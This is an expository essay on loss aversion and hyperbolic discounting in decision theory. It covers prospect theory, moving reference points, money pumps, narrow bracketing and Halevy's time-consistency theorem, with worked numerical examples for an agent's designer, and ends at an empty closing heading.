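# Loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting in one system of choice

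## Loss aversion, hyperbolic discounting and what coherence means

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Someone who turns down a coin flip that pays $110 on heads and costs $100 on tails is probably loss-averse. Hyperbolic discounting is a pattern of devaluing delayed rewards in which an extra day of waiting matters a great deal when the reward is close and hardly at all when it is far off. Someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if both payments were a month away, discounts in roughly this way.

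Psychologists and economists have repeatedly found loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting in people, and both fit poorly with the textbook model of a rational agent. It is not obvious whether one system (a person, an investment rule, a program that maximises reward) could have both and still be coherent, mostly because "coherent" has several meanings and the two habits conflict with different ones.

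### Gains, losses and the kink

The textbook account of choice under risk is expected utility theory. An agent gives every outcome a number, its utility, multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results and picks the option with the largest total. For a gamble that changes the agent's wealth W by x₁ with probability p₁, by x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the total is

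Σ pᵢ · u(W + xᵢ)

Economists usually assume that u rises with wealth but more and more slowly, which makes the agent cautious, so it prefers a sure $500 to a 50% chance of $1,000. As Barberis explains in *Thirty Years of Prospect Theory in Economics* (2012), drawing on a result of Matthew Rabin's, this caution can't account for the refused coin flip. The stakes are tiny next to most people's wealth, and the utility curve is nearly straight over such a small range. If u is the logarithm of wealth, for instance, anyone who owns more than $1,100 should take the flip, but most people don't.

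Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, changes what the agent attaches value to. Instead of total wealth, it values gains and losses, counted from a reference point: the level from which an outcome counts as one or the other. The reference point might be what the agent owns now, or what it expected to get. A value function, v, then turns each gain or loss x into a number. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave v the form that most later work uses:

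v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ · (−x)^0.88 for a loss (x < 0), with λ = 2.25

The loss weight λ is how many times as much a loss counts as an equal gain, so λ above 1 means loss aversion. The exponent below 1 produces diminishing sensitivity, so the difference between $100 and $200 matters more than the difference between $1,000 and $1,100, for both gains and losses. Both values are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts for a flat fee of $25. These values are the standard illustration, but later measurements differ.

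At the reference point the value function has a kink, meaning a point where its slope jumps. One dollar to the right of zero the slope is 0.88, and one dollar to the left it is 1.98. (Strictly, with an exponent below 1 both slopes grow without limit as x approaches zero, and it is their ratio that stays at 2.25. With an exponent of exactly 1 the slopes are 1 and λ, and the kink is a plain corner.)

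Take a 50:50 bet to win $150 or lose $100. Its expected value in money is +$25. The value of the gain is 150^0.88, about 82.2. The value of the loss is −2.25 × 100^0.88, about −129.5. Half of each gives

0.5 × 82.2 − 0.5 × 129.5 ≈ −23.6

which is below zero, the value of staying put, so the agent refuses. Change λ to 1 and leave everything else alone, and the total becomes about +12.3. The agent accepts.

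The best evidence in the 1992 experiment that people have a kink at zero, and aren't just cautious about spread-out gambles, comes from a pair of questions that differ only in where zero falls. Tversky and Kahneman first gave students an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50, and asked how large the possible win would have to be to make up for raising the possible loss to $50. The median answer was $112, or about $2.07 of extra gain for each extra dollar of loss. They then added $70 to every fixed amount, so that nobody could lose anything, which left the spread of the starting gamble and the reduction in its worse outcome unchanged. The students now asked for only 97 cents of extra gain for each dollar of that reduction.

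Few people care only about gains and losses. Barberis notes that models that leave out the level of consumption do so for convenience, and that the level surely matters too. A fuller model includes both the level and gains and losses, giving u(c) + η · v(c − r), where c is the outcome, r is the reference point, and η is the weight on gain-loss utility, v(c − r).

Prospect theory also changes the probabilities. This is separate from the kink, so a designer can combine λ = 2.25 with true probabilities, or λ = 1 with distorted ones. The agent replaces each probability with a decision weight, which is too large for unlikely extremes and too small for likely ones. With the 1992 medians, a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 13%, and a 90% chance gets about 71%. This is how the theory explains people who buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Barberis stresses that the weighting isn't a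 mistake about the odds, since a ticket buyer may know that the chance of winning is one in a thousand and still give the prize more than a thousandth of the weight. In the $150 bet the effect is small. The two probabilities of one half become weights of 0.42 for the gain and 0.45 for the loss, which moves the total from −23.6 to about −24.2.

The fitted curves only approximate the answers of the students they were fitted to. Under the full 1992 formula, someone who might lose $100 on a coin flip would need a possible win of about $274 to accept. When asked directly, the students gave a median answer of $202.

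### Three ways to discount a delay

For choices over time, the textbook model goes back to a 1937 article by Paul Samuelson. It multiplies the utility of each period by a discount function, D(t), and adds up the results. D(t) is the weight the agent gives now to a unit of value arriving after delay t. Samuelson's discount function is exponential, D(t) = γ^t, where γ is a number just below 1, so value falls by the same proportion in every period. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, point out that Samuelson called it arbitrary to assume that people behave this way and rejected any reading of the model as advice about welfare. They say economists adopted it anyway, largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest.

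In the mid-1950s, Robert Strotz showed that people who discount in any way other than exponentially will want to restrict their own later choices. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits him with the first formal theory of commitment in economics and quotes his examples. In one of them, Strotz says he took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest he could have used.

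Evidence that people and animals do discount in another way came mostly from psychology. George Ainslie proposed D(t) = 1/t in 1975, and James Mazur later suggested the version that most people now mean by hyperbolic discounting:

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

Here k sets how steep the curve is. The discount rate, the proportional rate at which the weight falls, is k/(1 + kt), so it shrinks as the delay t grows. Under exponential discounting the rate is constant.

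Laibson wanted a form similar to hyperbolic discounting that economists could still work with on paper. He took one that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had used in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and applied it to a single person. In this quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the weights are 1, βγ, βγ², βγ³ and so on. The factor β, which is below 1, represents present bias and applies equally to everything later than now. After the first drop, the weights fall exponentially.

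The table gives the weights, with parameters chosen so that all three functions are near one third at a delay of ten periods. The functions decline differently before then.

| Discount function | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 10 | Kept from 0 to 1 | Kept from 10 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 90% | 90% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 83% | 94% |
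| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, γ = 0.93 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 65% | 93% |

The last two columns explain the $100 and $110 example from Frederick and colleagues. If the periods are days and the dollars are units of value, the hyperbolic agent compares 100 now with 110/1.2, or 91.7, and takes the $100. When both payments are moved a month later, it compares 100/7, or 14.3, with 110/7.2, or 15.3, and prefers to wait for the $110. The quasi-hyperbolic agent also switches. The exponential agent always values $110 a day later at 99% of the value of $100 a day sooner, so it takes the $100 both times.

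Treating dollars as units of value is a shortcut, because the theory is about when pleasures and pains arrive, and people can move money between dates. Ericson and Laibson's *Intertemporal Choice* (2018) traces this point to Frank Ramsey in 1928. Anyone who can borrow and lend at interest rate r should be equally happy with £1 now or £(1 + r) next year, however impatient they are to consume.

Only loss aversion is a kink in the utility function. Hyperbolic discounting changes the weight given to each date and leaves the utility of each outcome unchanged. The sharp drop in quasi-hyperbolic weights after the present is therefore a feature of the discount function. In these formulas, β shrinks tomorrow's gain and tomorrow's loss by the same factor, whereas λ scales losses relative to gains on the same day. An agent can be loss averse without discounting hyperbolically, or discount hyperbolically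 without being loss averse.

### Four tests of coherence

People who call a set of preferences coherent usually have one of four requirements in mind.

The mildest coherence requirement is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Any agent that gives each option a single number and chooses the option with the largest number satisfies it. An agent that follows the formulas for loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting does this at any one moment, as long as the reference point doesn't change while the agent compares its options.

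Independence is more demanding. If two gambles give the same result in some event, changing that shared result shouldn't change which gamble the agent prefers. Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 156 money managers, with payoffs that depended on the difference between that day's and the next day's closing values of the Dow Jones index. In one problem, both options paid $25,000 if the difference was below 30 points. Otherwise the safe option still paid $25,000, while the risky one paid nothing between 30 and 35 points and $75,000 above that. Here 68% chose the safe option. The other problem was identical except that both options paid nothing below 30 points, and 77% chose the risky option. Of the managers, 53% chose the safe option in the first problem and the risky one in the second, which no expected utility maximiser can do.

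Prospect theory explains that switch by probability weighting, in which a drop from certainty matters more than the same drop in a probability that was already below one. Loss aversion plays no part, since nobody in either problem could lose money. A loss-averse agent still maximises expected utility if it has a fixed reference point and uses true probabilities. Its kinked value function v is then its utility function, so it passes the test whatever its λ.

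An agent should also never choose a dominated option, one that another option matches or beats however things turn out. The 1979 version of prospect theory can fail here because it transforms each probability separately. A 10% chance of $100 is plainly better than a gamble that pays $100 with probability 5% and $99 with probability 5%. But if the agent applies the 1992 weighting curve to each 5% chance separately, each gets a weight of about 13%, or 26% in all, while the single 10% chance gets only 19%. The worse gamble therefore gets the higher value, 15.1 against 10.7. Kahneman and Tversky had avoided this problem by assuming that people discard obviously dominated options before evaluating the rest. Their 1992 version doesn't need that assumption, because it applies the curve to cumulative probabilities (the chance of winning at least $100, then at least $99). The two 5% chances together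 then get the same 19% and the better gamble gets the higher value, though the theory still violates independence.

Of these requirements, hyperbolic discounting threatens the fourth, time consistency. The agent should still prefer, when a date comes, what it earlier preferred for that date, unless it has learned something new. Ericson and Laibson let preferences depend on circumstances, so a runner who skips training because of a twisted ankle hasn't been inconsistent.

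Time consistency is easy to confuse with two other properties, which Halevy (2015) formally separates from it in *Time Consistency*. Under stationarity, adding the same delay to two dated rewards never changes which one the agent prefers at a given moment of choice. Under time invariance, preferences depend on the delay from the moment of choice, not on the calendar date. Halevy proves that any two of the three properties imply the third.

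Experimenters usually ask both questions in the same sitting, so the $100 and $110 reversal they find is only a failure of stationarity. To conclude that the person will abandon the plan when the month is up, one has to assume time invariance, meaning that the same discount function starts afresh each day. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting as Laibson uses it does start afresh, so the relative value of two days changes when the first arrives, as the table's numbers show. On Monday, value arriving on Wednesday is worth 93% of the same value on Tuesday, because β applies to both days and cancels out. On Tuesday it is worth 65%, because Tuesday is now the present and β applies only to Wednesday.

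Suppose the agent instead kept Monday's weight for each calendar date, so that on Tuesday it still used 0.65 for Tuesday and 0.61 for Wednesday. It would never change its mind, so it would be time-consistent, even though its weights would have the same lopsided shape and fail stationarity just as badly. Frederick and colleagues describe the opposite case, an agent that discounts exponentially on both days but at a different rate on each. It satisfies stationarity every day but still breaks its plans. It isn't clear that failing stationarity is a problem in itself. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds no intuitive appeal in stationarity, though he grants that time consistency has some.

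Real designs can pass some of these tests and fail others. An agent with a kinked value function, a fixed reference point, true probabilities and hyperbolic discounting that restarts each day passes transitivity, independence and dominance at every moment, but fails time consistency. If it instead has exponential discounting and the 1992 probability weights, it keeps its plans for certain rewards at known dates but fails independence. Calling either agent incoherent without naming the test it fails doesn't tell its builder which part to change.

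## Fixing the reference point and the weight on losses

Suppose a builder picks one level of wealth, say $50,000, and makes each dollar below it count 2.25 times as much as each dollar above it:

u(W) = W − 50,000 if W ≥ 50,000

u(W) = 2.25 · (W − 50,000) if W < 50,000

Because this kink never moves, an agent that uses true probabilities is still an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Besides transitivity and independence, the standard axioms require only that the agent can rank any two gambles and that its rankings don't jump when a probability changes slightly. None of these axioms limits the shape of u, so u can have a kink.

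The drawback is that this agent dislikes small bets only when its wealth is close to the kink. At exactly $50,000, a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100 is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 225 = −57.5, so the agent refuses it. At $50,200, both results lie above the kink, the flip is worth +5, and the agent accepts. It also accepts at $49,000, where both results lie below the kink. The agent refuses the flip only when its wealth is within $92 of the kink.

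*Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, by Kőszegi and Rabin, cites a survey by Nicholas Barberis, Ming Huang and Richard Thaler in which most MBA students, most financial advisers and most of a group of investors with median financial wealth above $10 million turned down an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. A single kink in utility at a fixed level of wealth could not explain all these refusals, because it could not be close to the wealth of everyone who refused.

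### Why the kink has to move

Rabin showed in 2000 that using a curved u with no kink to produce the same caution at every level of wealth leads to absurd results.

Take an agent that refuses an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, whatever its wealth W. Refusing means that

u(W + 11) − u(W) ≤ u(W) − u(W − 10)

so the next 11 dollars are worth no more, all together, than the last 10. An average dollar in the upper stretch is therefore worth at most 10/11 of an average dollar in the lower one. If extra dollars never become more valuable as wealth rises, a dollar at the top of this $21 range is worth at most 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom. The same holds for the next $21, and the next. By the time the agent is $2,100 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was.

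Adding up the ranges gives 21 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 231, so no prize can be worth more to the agent than 231 dollars at their present value. For losses, each $21 range is worth at least 1.1 times the one above it, so losing $168 is at least as bad as losing 240 dollars at their present value. The agent must therefore refuse any coin flip that could lose it $168, even if it could win a trillion dollars. Rabin's more careful calculation lowers the $168 to $100.

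The argument works only if the same person would refuse the small bet at many levels of wealth, and researchers can't easily test that by making someone much richer. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, compare people with different levels of wealth instead. They reason that if most people who are €11 richer than you refuse the bet, you would probably refuse it too if you had another €11.

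If the kink in the value function moves with the agent's wealth, refusing small bets doesn't lead to the absurd result of refusing huge prizes, because the agent measures each bet's gains and losses from its current wealth. With λ = 2.25 and straight lines on either side of the kink, the agent refuses a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or win $110 at any wealth, but accepts if the prize is more than $225.

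Probability weighting could in theory also explain why the agent refuses the $11 bet. Even with linear utility, the agent refuses if it gives a 50% chance of winning a weight below 10/21, or about 0.476. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested this explanation on 77 students in Rotterdam, 88% of whom refused an even chance of winning €11 or losing €10. They measured how each student weighted probabilities and raised the chance of winning to cancel the distortion. Assuming that people weight probabilities the same way for gains and losses, this took a 63% chance of winning on average, and 74% of the students still refused. When they allowed the weighting to differ between gains and losses, as prospect theory does, the corrected chance was about even and 87% refused.

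They then offered two choices with identical final amounts. In the first, students received a payment and could then risk losing €10 of it to win €11. In the second, they chose between a sure €10 and a roughly even chance of €21 or nothing, so no option looked like a loss. The share playing safe was 78% in the first choice and 62% in the second. The authors name loss aversion as the only cause of Rabin's paradox, which seems too strong given that most students played safe even when no option looked like a loss. They attribute that remaining caution to the weighting of probabilities for gains. They also concede that some students may have treated the sure €10 as their reference point, so that ending up with nothing would still have felt like a loss.

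### Four candidates for the reference point

A model with a moving kink needs a rule for where the kink goes. Economists have mostly put it at the status quo, meaning what the agent has now, but the status quo can be ambiguous. Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, give the example of someone who buys a newspaper every morning. As he walks up to the news-stand, his status quo could be having no paper or buying one as usual. They suggest using current holdings for someone who trades over a short period, and customary consumption for someone who spends a similar budget repeatedly. Current holdings can become the reference point quickly. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch, owning a mug or a chocolate bar for a few minutes was enough to make people reluctant to swap it for the other.

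The reference point could also be a goal. Some studies of New York taxi drivers found that those who earned more early in the day worked less later, as if they had a daily target and lost interest after reaching it. But a fixed target implies that higher pay always reduces effort, and *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) cites evidence against that. Stadium vendors turn up more often on days when they can expect higher earnings, and bicycle messengers signed up for more shifts when an experimenter raised their commission. For an artificial agent, a permanent goal would also bring back the fixed kink and its narrow band of caution.

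Kőszegi and Rabin argue that the reference point is what the agent recently expected. Someone who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 experiences a loss, even though the money makes them richer. Someone who misses a concert they had planned to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go, though neither lost anything they owned. Shopkeepers don't feel a loss when they sell stock, because they expected to sell it. On this account, a taxi driver's target is roughly what the driver expected to earn that day.

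The evidence that expectations set the reference point was weaker than these examples suggest. In most experiments people expect to keep what they have, so a reference point based on expectations predicts the same choices as one based on the status quo. One exception is John List's finding that experienced sports-card collectors showed little reluctance to trade. Kőszegi and Rabin explain this by saying that these collectors expect to part with their cards, but experience could also have taught them to trade without changing their reference point. A study of the game show *Deal or No Deal* found that contestants turned down better offers after a run of bad news, which fits a reference point that adjusts slowly to events.

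The rule for setting the reference point can reverse a decision. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, an agent has a 50% chance of having to pay $100 and can buy full insurance for $55. Under the 1992 value function with true probabilities and the status quo as zero, buying insurance is worth −76.5 and going uninsured is worth −64.7, so the agent goes uninsured. If the agent had expected to pay the $55, the payment counts as neither gain nor loss, and buying insurance is worth 0. Going uninsured then means an even chance of being $55 better off or $45 worse off than expected, which is worth −15.1, so the agent buys the insurance.

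### Kőszegi and Rabin's model

Their 2006 model keeps the utility of the outcome and adds gain-loss utility. For a bundle of goods c and a reference bundle r, total utility is

U(c | r) = Σₖ [ uₖ(cₖ) + η · v(uₖ(cₖ) − uₖ(rₖ)) ]

The sum runs over the goods k, so the agent can feel a gain in shoes and a loss in money from the same purchase. The function v applies to differences in utility, so losing a $10 bill matters more than losing a paper clip. In the simplest version, v(x) is x for a gain and λx for a loss. If the agent expected a gamble, it compares what it gets with each possible outcome of the gamble and averages the results. Someone who expected either nothing or $100 therefore feels $50 as partly a gain and partly a loss.

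Using expectations as the reference point is circular, because the agent's expectations both depend on its choice and affect it. Kőszegi and Rabin resolve this with personal equilibrium, a plan that is the agent's best choice given the expectations the plan creates. This excludes any plan that the agent would abandon if it expected to follow it, since the agent couldn't reasonably expect to follow such a plan.

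Suppose the agent values a pair of shoes at 100 and each dollar at 1. The shoes have a known price of $120, with η = 1 and λ = 2.25. In the first case, the agent expects to buy them.

- If it buys, it gets 100 − 120 = −20, with no surprise in either direction.
- If it doesn't, it gains $120 it had written off and loses shoes it was counting on, for a total of 120 − 225 = −105.

So it buys. Now suppose it expects to go home without them.

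- If it doesn't buy, it gets 0.
- If it buys, it gets −20, plus 100 for the unexpected shoes, minus 2.25 × 120 = 270 for the unexpected spending, for a total of −190.

So the agent doesn't buy. Both plans are personal equilibria, as they are at any price from $61.54 to $162.50. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the agent adopts the plan with the highest expected utility among those it would carry through, which they call the preferred personal equilibrium. Here that is the plan not to buy, which has an expected utility of 0, compared with −20 for the plan to buy.

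In general, if everything is certain and v is linear on each side of the reference point, an agent that picks its preferred equilibrium chooses whatever maximises the utility of the outcome, so loss aversion has no effect on its choice.

It does have an effect when prices are uncertain. If the shoes are equally likely to cost nothing or $50, the only personal equilibrium is to buy at either price. The agent would take free shoes, so it already half expects to own a pair, and it then pays $50 to avoid losing them. This plan is worth 75 before counting gains and losses. The chance of paying more than it might have paid reduces that value by 12.5 × (λ − 1), or 15.6 when λ = 2.25. Once λ passes 7, the plan's value is negative, and the agent would have been better off if the shop had been closed. It can't plan never to buy, because it knows it would break that plan if the shoes were free.

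Other people can also exploit the agent's expectations. Kőszegi and Rabin mention car dealers who promise a very low price and raise it once the customer is used to the idea of owning the car. If the agent was sure it would get the shoes for $50, it will pay up to about $119 for them, though they are worth only 100 to it. Above that price, the extra spending hurts more than losing the shoes.

A modeller also has to specify which expectations count. The model uses the agent's beliefs from the recent past, starting when the agent first focused on the decision. Someone who has thought about the shoes for weeks can therefore respond differently to the same price than someone who has just noticed them in a window. Kőszegi and Rabin leave the modeller to judge when that focus began.

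### Can trades lead the agent in a circle?

If the reference point follows the agent's holdings, each trade changes the preferences that govern the next one. The agent might then pay a small fee to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and another to swap C for A. A dealer could repeat this cycle to keep collecting fees, a scheme known as a money pump.

The simple version of the formula above rules this out for trades without risk. Let the reference point be whatever the agent holds now. For any proposed trade, let G be the total utility of the goods it would gain and L the total utility of those it would give up, both measured by the underlying functions uₖ. The trade changes U by

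(G − L) + η(G − λL) = (1 + η)G − (1 + ηλ)L

so the agent accepts only if G is more than (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η) times L. When λ is at least 1, that ratio is at least 1, so G must exceed L. Every trade the agent accepts therefore raises its underlying utility. A circle would have to end with higher underlying utility than it started with, while holding the same goods, which is impossible. With λ below 1 the protection disappears, because the agent would accept some trades that lower its underlying utility.

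The drawback of this safety is that the agent turns down some good trades. With η = 1 and λ = 2.25, the ratio is 1.625, so an agent holding a mug worth 10 refuses a radio worth 12 or a lamp worth 15 and accepts only something worth more than 16.25. It can refuse every step in a series of small improvements, and two agents with identical tastes can end up with different goods because they started with different ones. This reluctance may fade with practice, at least in people. *In the Long Run We All Trade* reports an experiment in which willingness to trade rose sharply between the first trading period and the second.

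The proof depends on v being straight on both sides of zero. Tversky and Kahneman's 1991 theory of choice between bundles of goods also has diminishing sensitivity, and Munro and Sugden show that it allows circles. In their example there are two goods and three bundles, x = (1, 3), y = (2, 2) and z = (3, 1). They give the agent these values for changes in each good:

| Change | Lose 2 | Lose 1 | Gain 1 | Gain 2 |
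|---|---|---|---|---|
| First good | −14 | −13 | 12 | 13 |
| Second good | −18 | −10 | 9 | 17 |

Losses count more than equal gains throughout. Moving from x to y gains one unit of the first good and loses one of the second, which is worth 12 − 10 = 2. Moving from y to z is worth 2 for the same reason. Moving from z back to x loses two units of the first good and gains two of the second, which is worth −14 + 17 = 3. The agent would have paid a little for each of these trades, but together they return it to where it started.

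This happens because the agent acquired the first good in two steps, each worth 12, but gave both units back in one step that it valued as a loss of only 14. Diminishing sensitivity reduced the large loss by more than loss aversion increased it. Such a circle of trades needs at least three bundles, since Kőszegi and Rabin prove that their agent never wants to undo a riskless swap it has just accepted, even with diminishing sensitivity. It also depends on the value functions. If two goods are valued only by gains and losses, and each good's value function is a scaled version of the 1992 power function, no circle can arise as long as λ is at least 1, because there is a fixed rate of exchange between the goods at which every accepted trade is an improvement.

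Munro and Sugden knew of no evidence that people trade in circles for this reason. Their theory rules out such circles by assumption, and they show that a value function that bends downwards for losses as well as gains satisfies the assumption. A builder who wants a guarantee against such circles can use this kind of function, but the agent then loses the taste for gambling over losses that prospect theory was meant to explain. The builder could instead drop their assumption that the agent ignores how today's trade will change tomorrow's reference point, though people often do ignore this, according to an experiment by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler that Munro and Sugden cite.

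For trades that involve risk, Robert Sugden's *Reference-dependent subjective expected utility* describes a restricted theory that rules out cycles even when the reference point is uncertain, given some further weak assumptions. But immunity to money pumps is a weak requirement. *On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) shows that behaviour can meet it while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions.

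### Two decisions judged separately

An agent that trades sensibly can still lose money if it measures gains and losses one decision at a time. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave people two choices to make together. As LessWrong's *AD/BC problem* sets them out, the first was between

- A, a sure gain of $240
- B, a 25% chance of gaining $1,000 and a 75% chance of nothing

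and the second was between

- C, a sure loss of $750
- D, a 75% chance of losing $1,000 and a 25% chance of losing nothing.

The classroom exercise *Preference reversal*, which uses the same amounts in euros, reports that 84% of people in large experiments chose A and 87% chose D. If the same people answered both questions, at least 71% must have chosen both A and D.

A and D together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. B and C are $10 better for both a win and a loss, so most people chose a dominated combination when they chose A and D.

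Diminishing sensitivity is enough to produce the choice of A and D, and loss aversion plays no part in it. The loss-aversion coefficient λ doesn't apply to the first choice, which involves only gains, and it multiplies both options equally in the second. Under the 1992 value function, A and D have the higher values even when outcomes are weighted by their true probabilities. The sure $240 (A) is worth 124 and the gamble (B) 109, while the sure loss (C) is worth −762 and the risky one (D) −737. An agent whose value function is kinked at the reference point but linear on either side would choose B and be indifferent between C and D.

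That agent is still vulnerable. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009) that almost anyone who judges decisions separately will choose a dominated combination in some pair of simple problems. The only exceptions are agents with constant absolute risk aversion, whose attitude to a given bet doesn't depend on how much they already have.

Such a pair is easy to build for an agent with λ = 2.25 whose value function is linear in gains and linear in losses. The agent refuses the flip that wins $110 or loses $100. It is then offered a choice between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $1,108 or $899. Both options are pure gains, so it takes the gamble for its higher average of $1,003.50. If it had accepted the first flip and taken the sure $1,000, it would have had an even chance of $1,110 or $900, which is $2 more in the good outcome and $1 more in the bad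 one.

In Rabin and Weizsäcker's laboratory version of the 1981 problem, with real money, 28% of participants chose a dominated combination, a much smaller share than in 1981 but still a large one. More did so in a representative survey with larger, hypothetical stakes. The working-paper version, *Narrow bracketing and dominated choices*, estimates from the survey that about 83% of people judge such decisions separately. When the researchers showed participants the combined results, dominated choices disappeared in the laboratory and became much rarer in the survey.

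A program can combine decisions this way, but only a limited number of them, since ten yes-or-no decisions already make 1,024 combinations. The more decisions the agent evaluates together, the less it shows the aversion to small bets that the moving reference point was meant to produce. Paul Samuelson discussed a person who refuses an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. An agent with λ = 2.25 and value linear in gains and in losses also refuses, since the bet is worth −12.5 to it. But if it judges 100 such bets as a single gamble, the expected gain is $5,000 and the chance of losing anything is less than one in 2,000, so it accepts.

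## Choosing a discount function and checking that plans hold

The gambles in the last section paid out immediately. When rewards arrive on different dates, someone building an agent also has to choose a discount function, and some functions make the agent abandon its own plans.

An agent with the hyperbolic discount function D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.1t), with t in days, can choose either 100 units of value on day 30 or 150 on day 40. On day 0, the 100 is worth 100/4 = 25 and the 150 is worth 150/5 = 30, so the agent plans to wait for the 150. If the agent always measures t from the present, its preference reverses by day 30. The 100 is then available immediately and is worth 100, while the 150 is ten days away and is worth 150/2 = 75, so the agent takes the 100.

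The hyperbolic agent switches its choice on day 20, when both rewards are worth 50, although it has learned nothing new. An exponential agent would never switch. It waits if γ is above about 0.96 and plans from the start to take the 100 if γ is lower.

### Where the hyperbola comes from

The function 1/(1 + kt) belongs to a family of discount functions that George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec derived in 1992 from a pattern called the common difference effect. Suppose someone is indifferent between a small reward now and a larger one after a delay t. If both rewards are delayed by the same additional time s, the person prefers the larger one. To make them indifferent again, the larger reward has to come even later, and how much later determines the shape of the discount function.

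al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2005), in *A Note on the Loewenstein-Prelec Theory of Intertemporal Choice*, assume that the larger reward has to arrive after a delay of s + t + ast, where a is a positive constant. In the example, a is 0.1. The agent is indifferent between 100 now and 150 in five days. If the 100 moves to day 10, the 150 has to move to day 10 + 5 + 0.1 × 10 × 5 = 20, which is why the agent was indifferent when the rewards were 10 and 20 days away. If the 100 moves to day 30, the 150 can come as late as day 50. On day 0 the agent is therefore happy to wait until day 40.

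The formula follows in a few steps. Call the small reward x and the large one y. Indifference now means that v(x) = v(y) · D(t). Multiplying both sides by D(s) gives v(x) · D(s) = v(y) · D(s) · D(t). By the assumption about delays, v(x) · D(s) also equals v(y) · D(s + t + ast), so

D(s + t + ast) = D(s) · D(t)

Let X = 1 + as and Y = 1 + at. Then 1 + a(s + t + ast) is exactly XY. If G is the discount function rewritten in terms of these new quantities, G(XY) = G(X) · G(Y). The only decreasing functions with this property are powers, G(X) = X^c with c below zero. Writing c as −b/a, with b positive, gives the generalised hyperbola:

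D(t) = (1 + at)^(−b/a)

The discount function (1 + at)^(−b/a) has a discount rate of b/(1 + at). The rate starts at b and falls to half of that after a delay of 1/a. Setting b equal to a gives the ordinary hyperbola, and as a shrinks towards zero the function approaches the exponential e^(−bt).

Loewenstein and Prelec assumed that the larger reward must arrive after t + ks, with a constant k that depends on the two rewards. al-Nowaihi and Dhami object that the hyperbola doesn't follow from this, because k has to equal 1 + at, which depends on the delay and not on the rewards. This objection seems too harsh, since the two rewards determine t and therefore k. If D falls at every delay, the original assumption is enough to give the hyperbola. Swapping s and t doesn't change D(s) · D(t), so it can't change the combined delay t + ks either, and this requires k = 1 + at.

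An agent that may run forever needs b to be larger than a. With the ordinary hyperbola, a reward of 1 every day forever and a reward of 2 every day forever both have infinite total value, so the agent can't rank them. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) suggests raising the hyperbola to a power above 1, which keeps the total finite and amounts to choosing b > a.

### Why two of the properties imply the third

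None of these choices of a and b prevents the reversal if the clock restarts and a is above zero. This follows from Halevy's theorem that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. The proof uses two rewards x and y, two delays p and q, two dates (say day 0 and day 30), and three statements.

- A: on day 0, the agent is indifferent between x on day p and y on day q.
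- B: on day 0, the agent is indifferent between x on day 30 + p and y on day 30 + q.
- C: on day 30, the agent is indifferent between x on day 30 + p and y on day 30 + q.

Stationarity means that A is true exactly when B is, since the date of choice stays the same and both rewards move by 30 days. Time consistency means that B is true exactly when C is, since the rewards keep their dates and only the date of choice moves. Time invariance means that A is true exactly when C is, since the delays are the same on both days. Any two of these properties make all three statements equivalent, so the third property must also hold. The argument works for any pair of dates, and for preference as well as indifference.

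In the example, x is 100, y is 150, p is 0 and q is 10. On day 0 the agent prefers 100 now to 150 in ten days, by 100 to 75, but it prefers 150 on day 40 to 100 on day 30, by 30 to 25. So it already fails stationarity, and its choice on day 30 can match only one of these two preferences. If the clock restarts, the agent takes the 100, as it would have on day 0, and breaks its plan. If it keeps its plan, it makes a different choice on day 30 from the one it would have made on day 0 at the same delays, and so gives up time invariance. (Halevy's classroom experiment found both students who kept their plans without being stationary and students who were stationary but changed their plans.)

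Schwarz objects in *Time consistency and stationarity* that time invariance is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose you like an occasional glass of wine, but not two days in a row. You had none yesterday and know you will have some in nine days, so you want wine today but not in ten days. That violates stationarity, yet you and your future self agree about both days. By the theorem, you must violate time invariance too, and you do, because on day 10 you won't want wine "today". Your tastes won't have changed by then, but you will have had wine the day before.

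Halevy states that his result doesn't assume that a reward's value is independent of what comes before and after it, but Schwarz thinks it does. The proof is valid either way, but Schwarz is right that a failure of time invariance needn't be a change of taste when rewards affect each other. If an agent's preferences cover whole histories, including the past, the agent can be time-consistent and have unchanging tastes without being stationary. This matters for a loss-averse agent whose reference point moves, because the value of today's income depends on what the agent had or expected yesterday.

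### Weights that keep a plan

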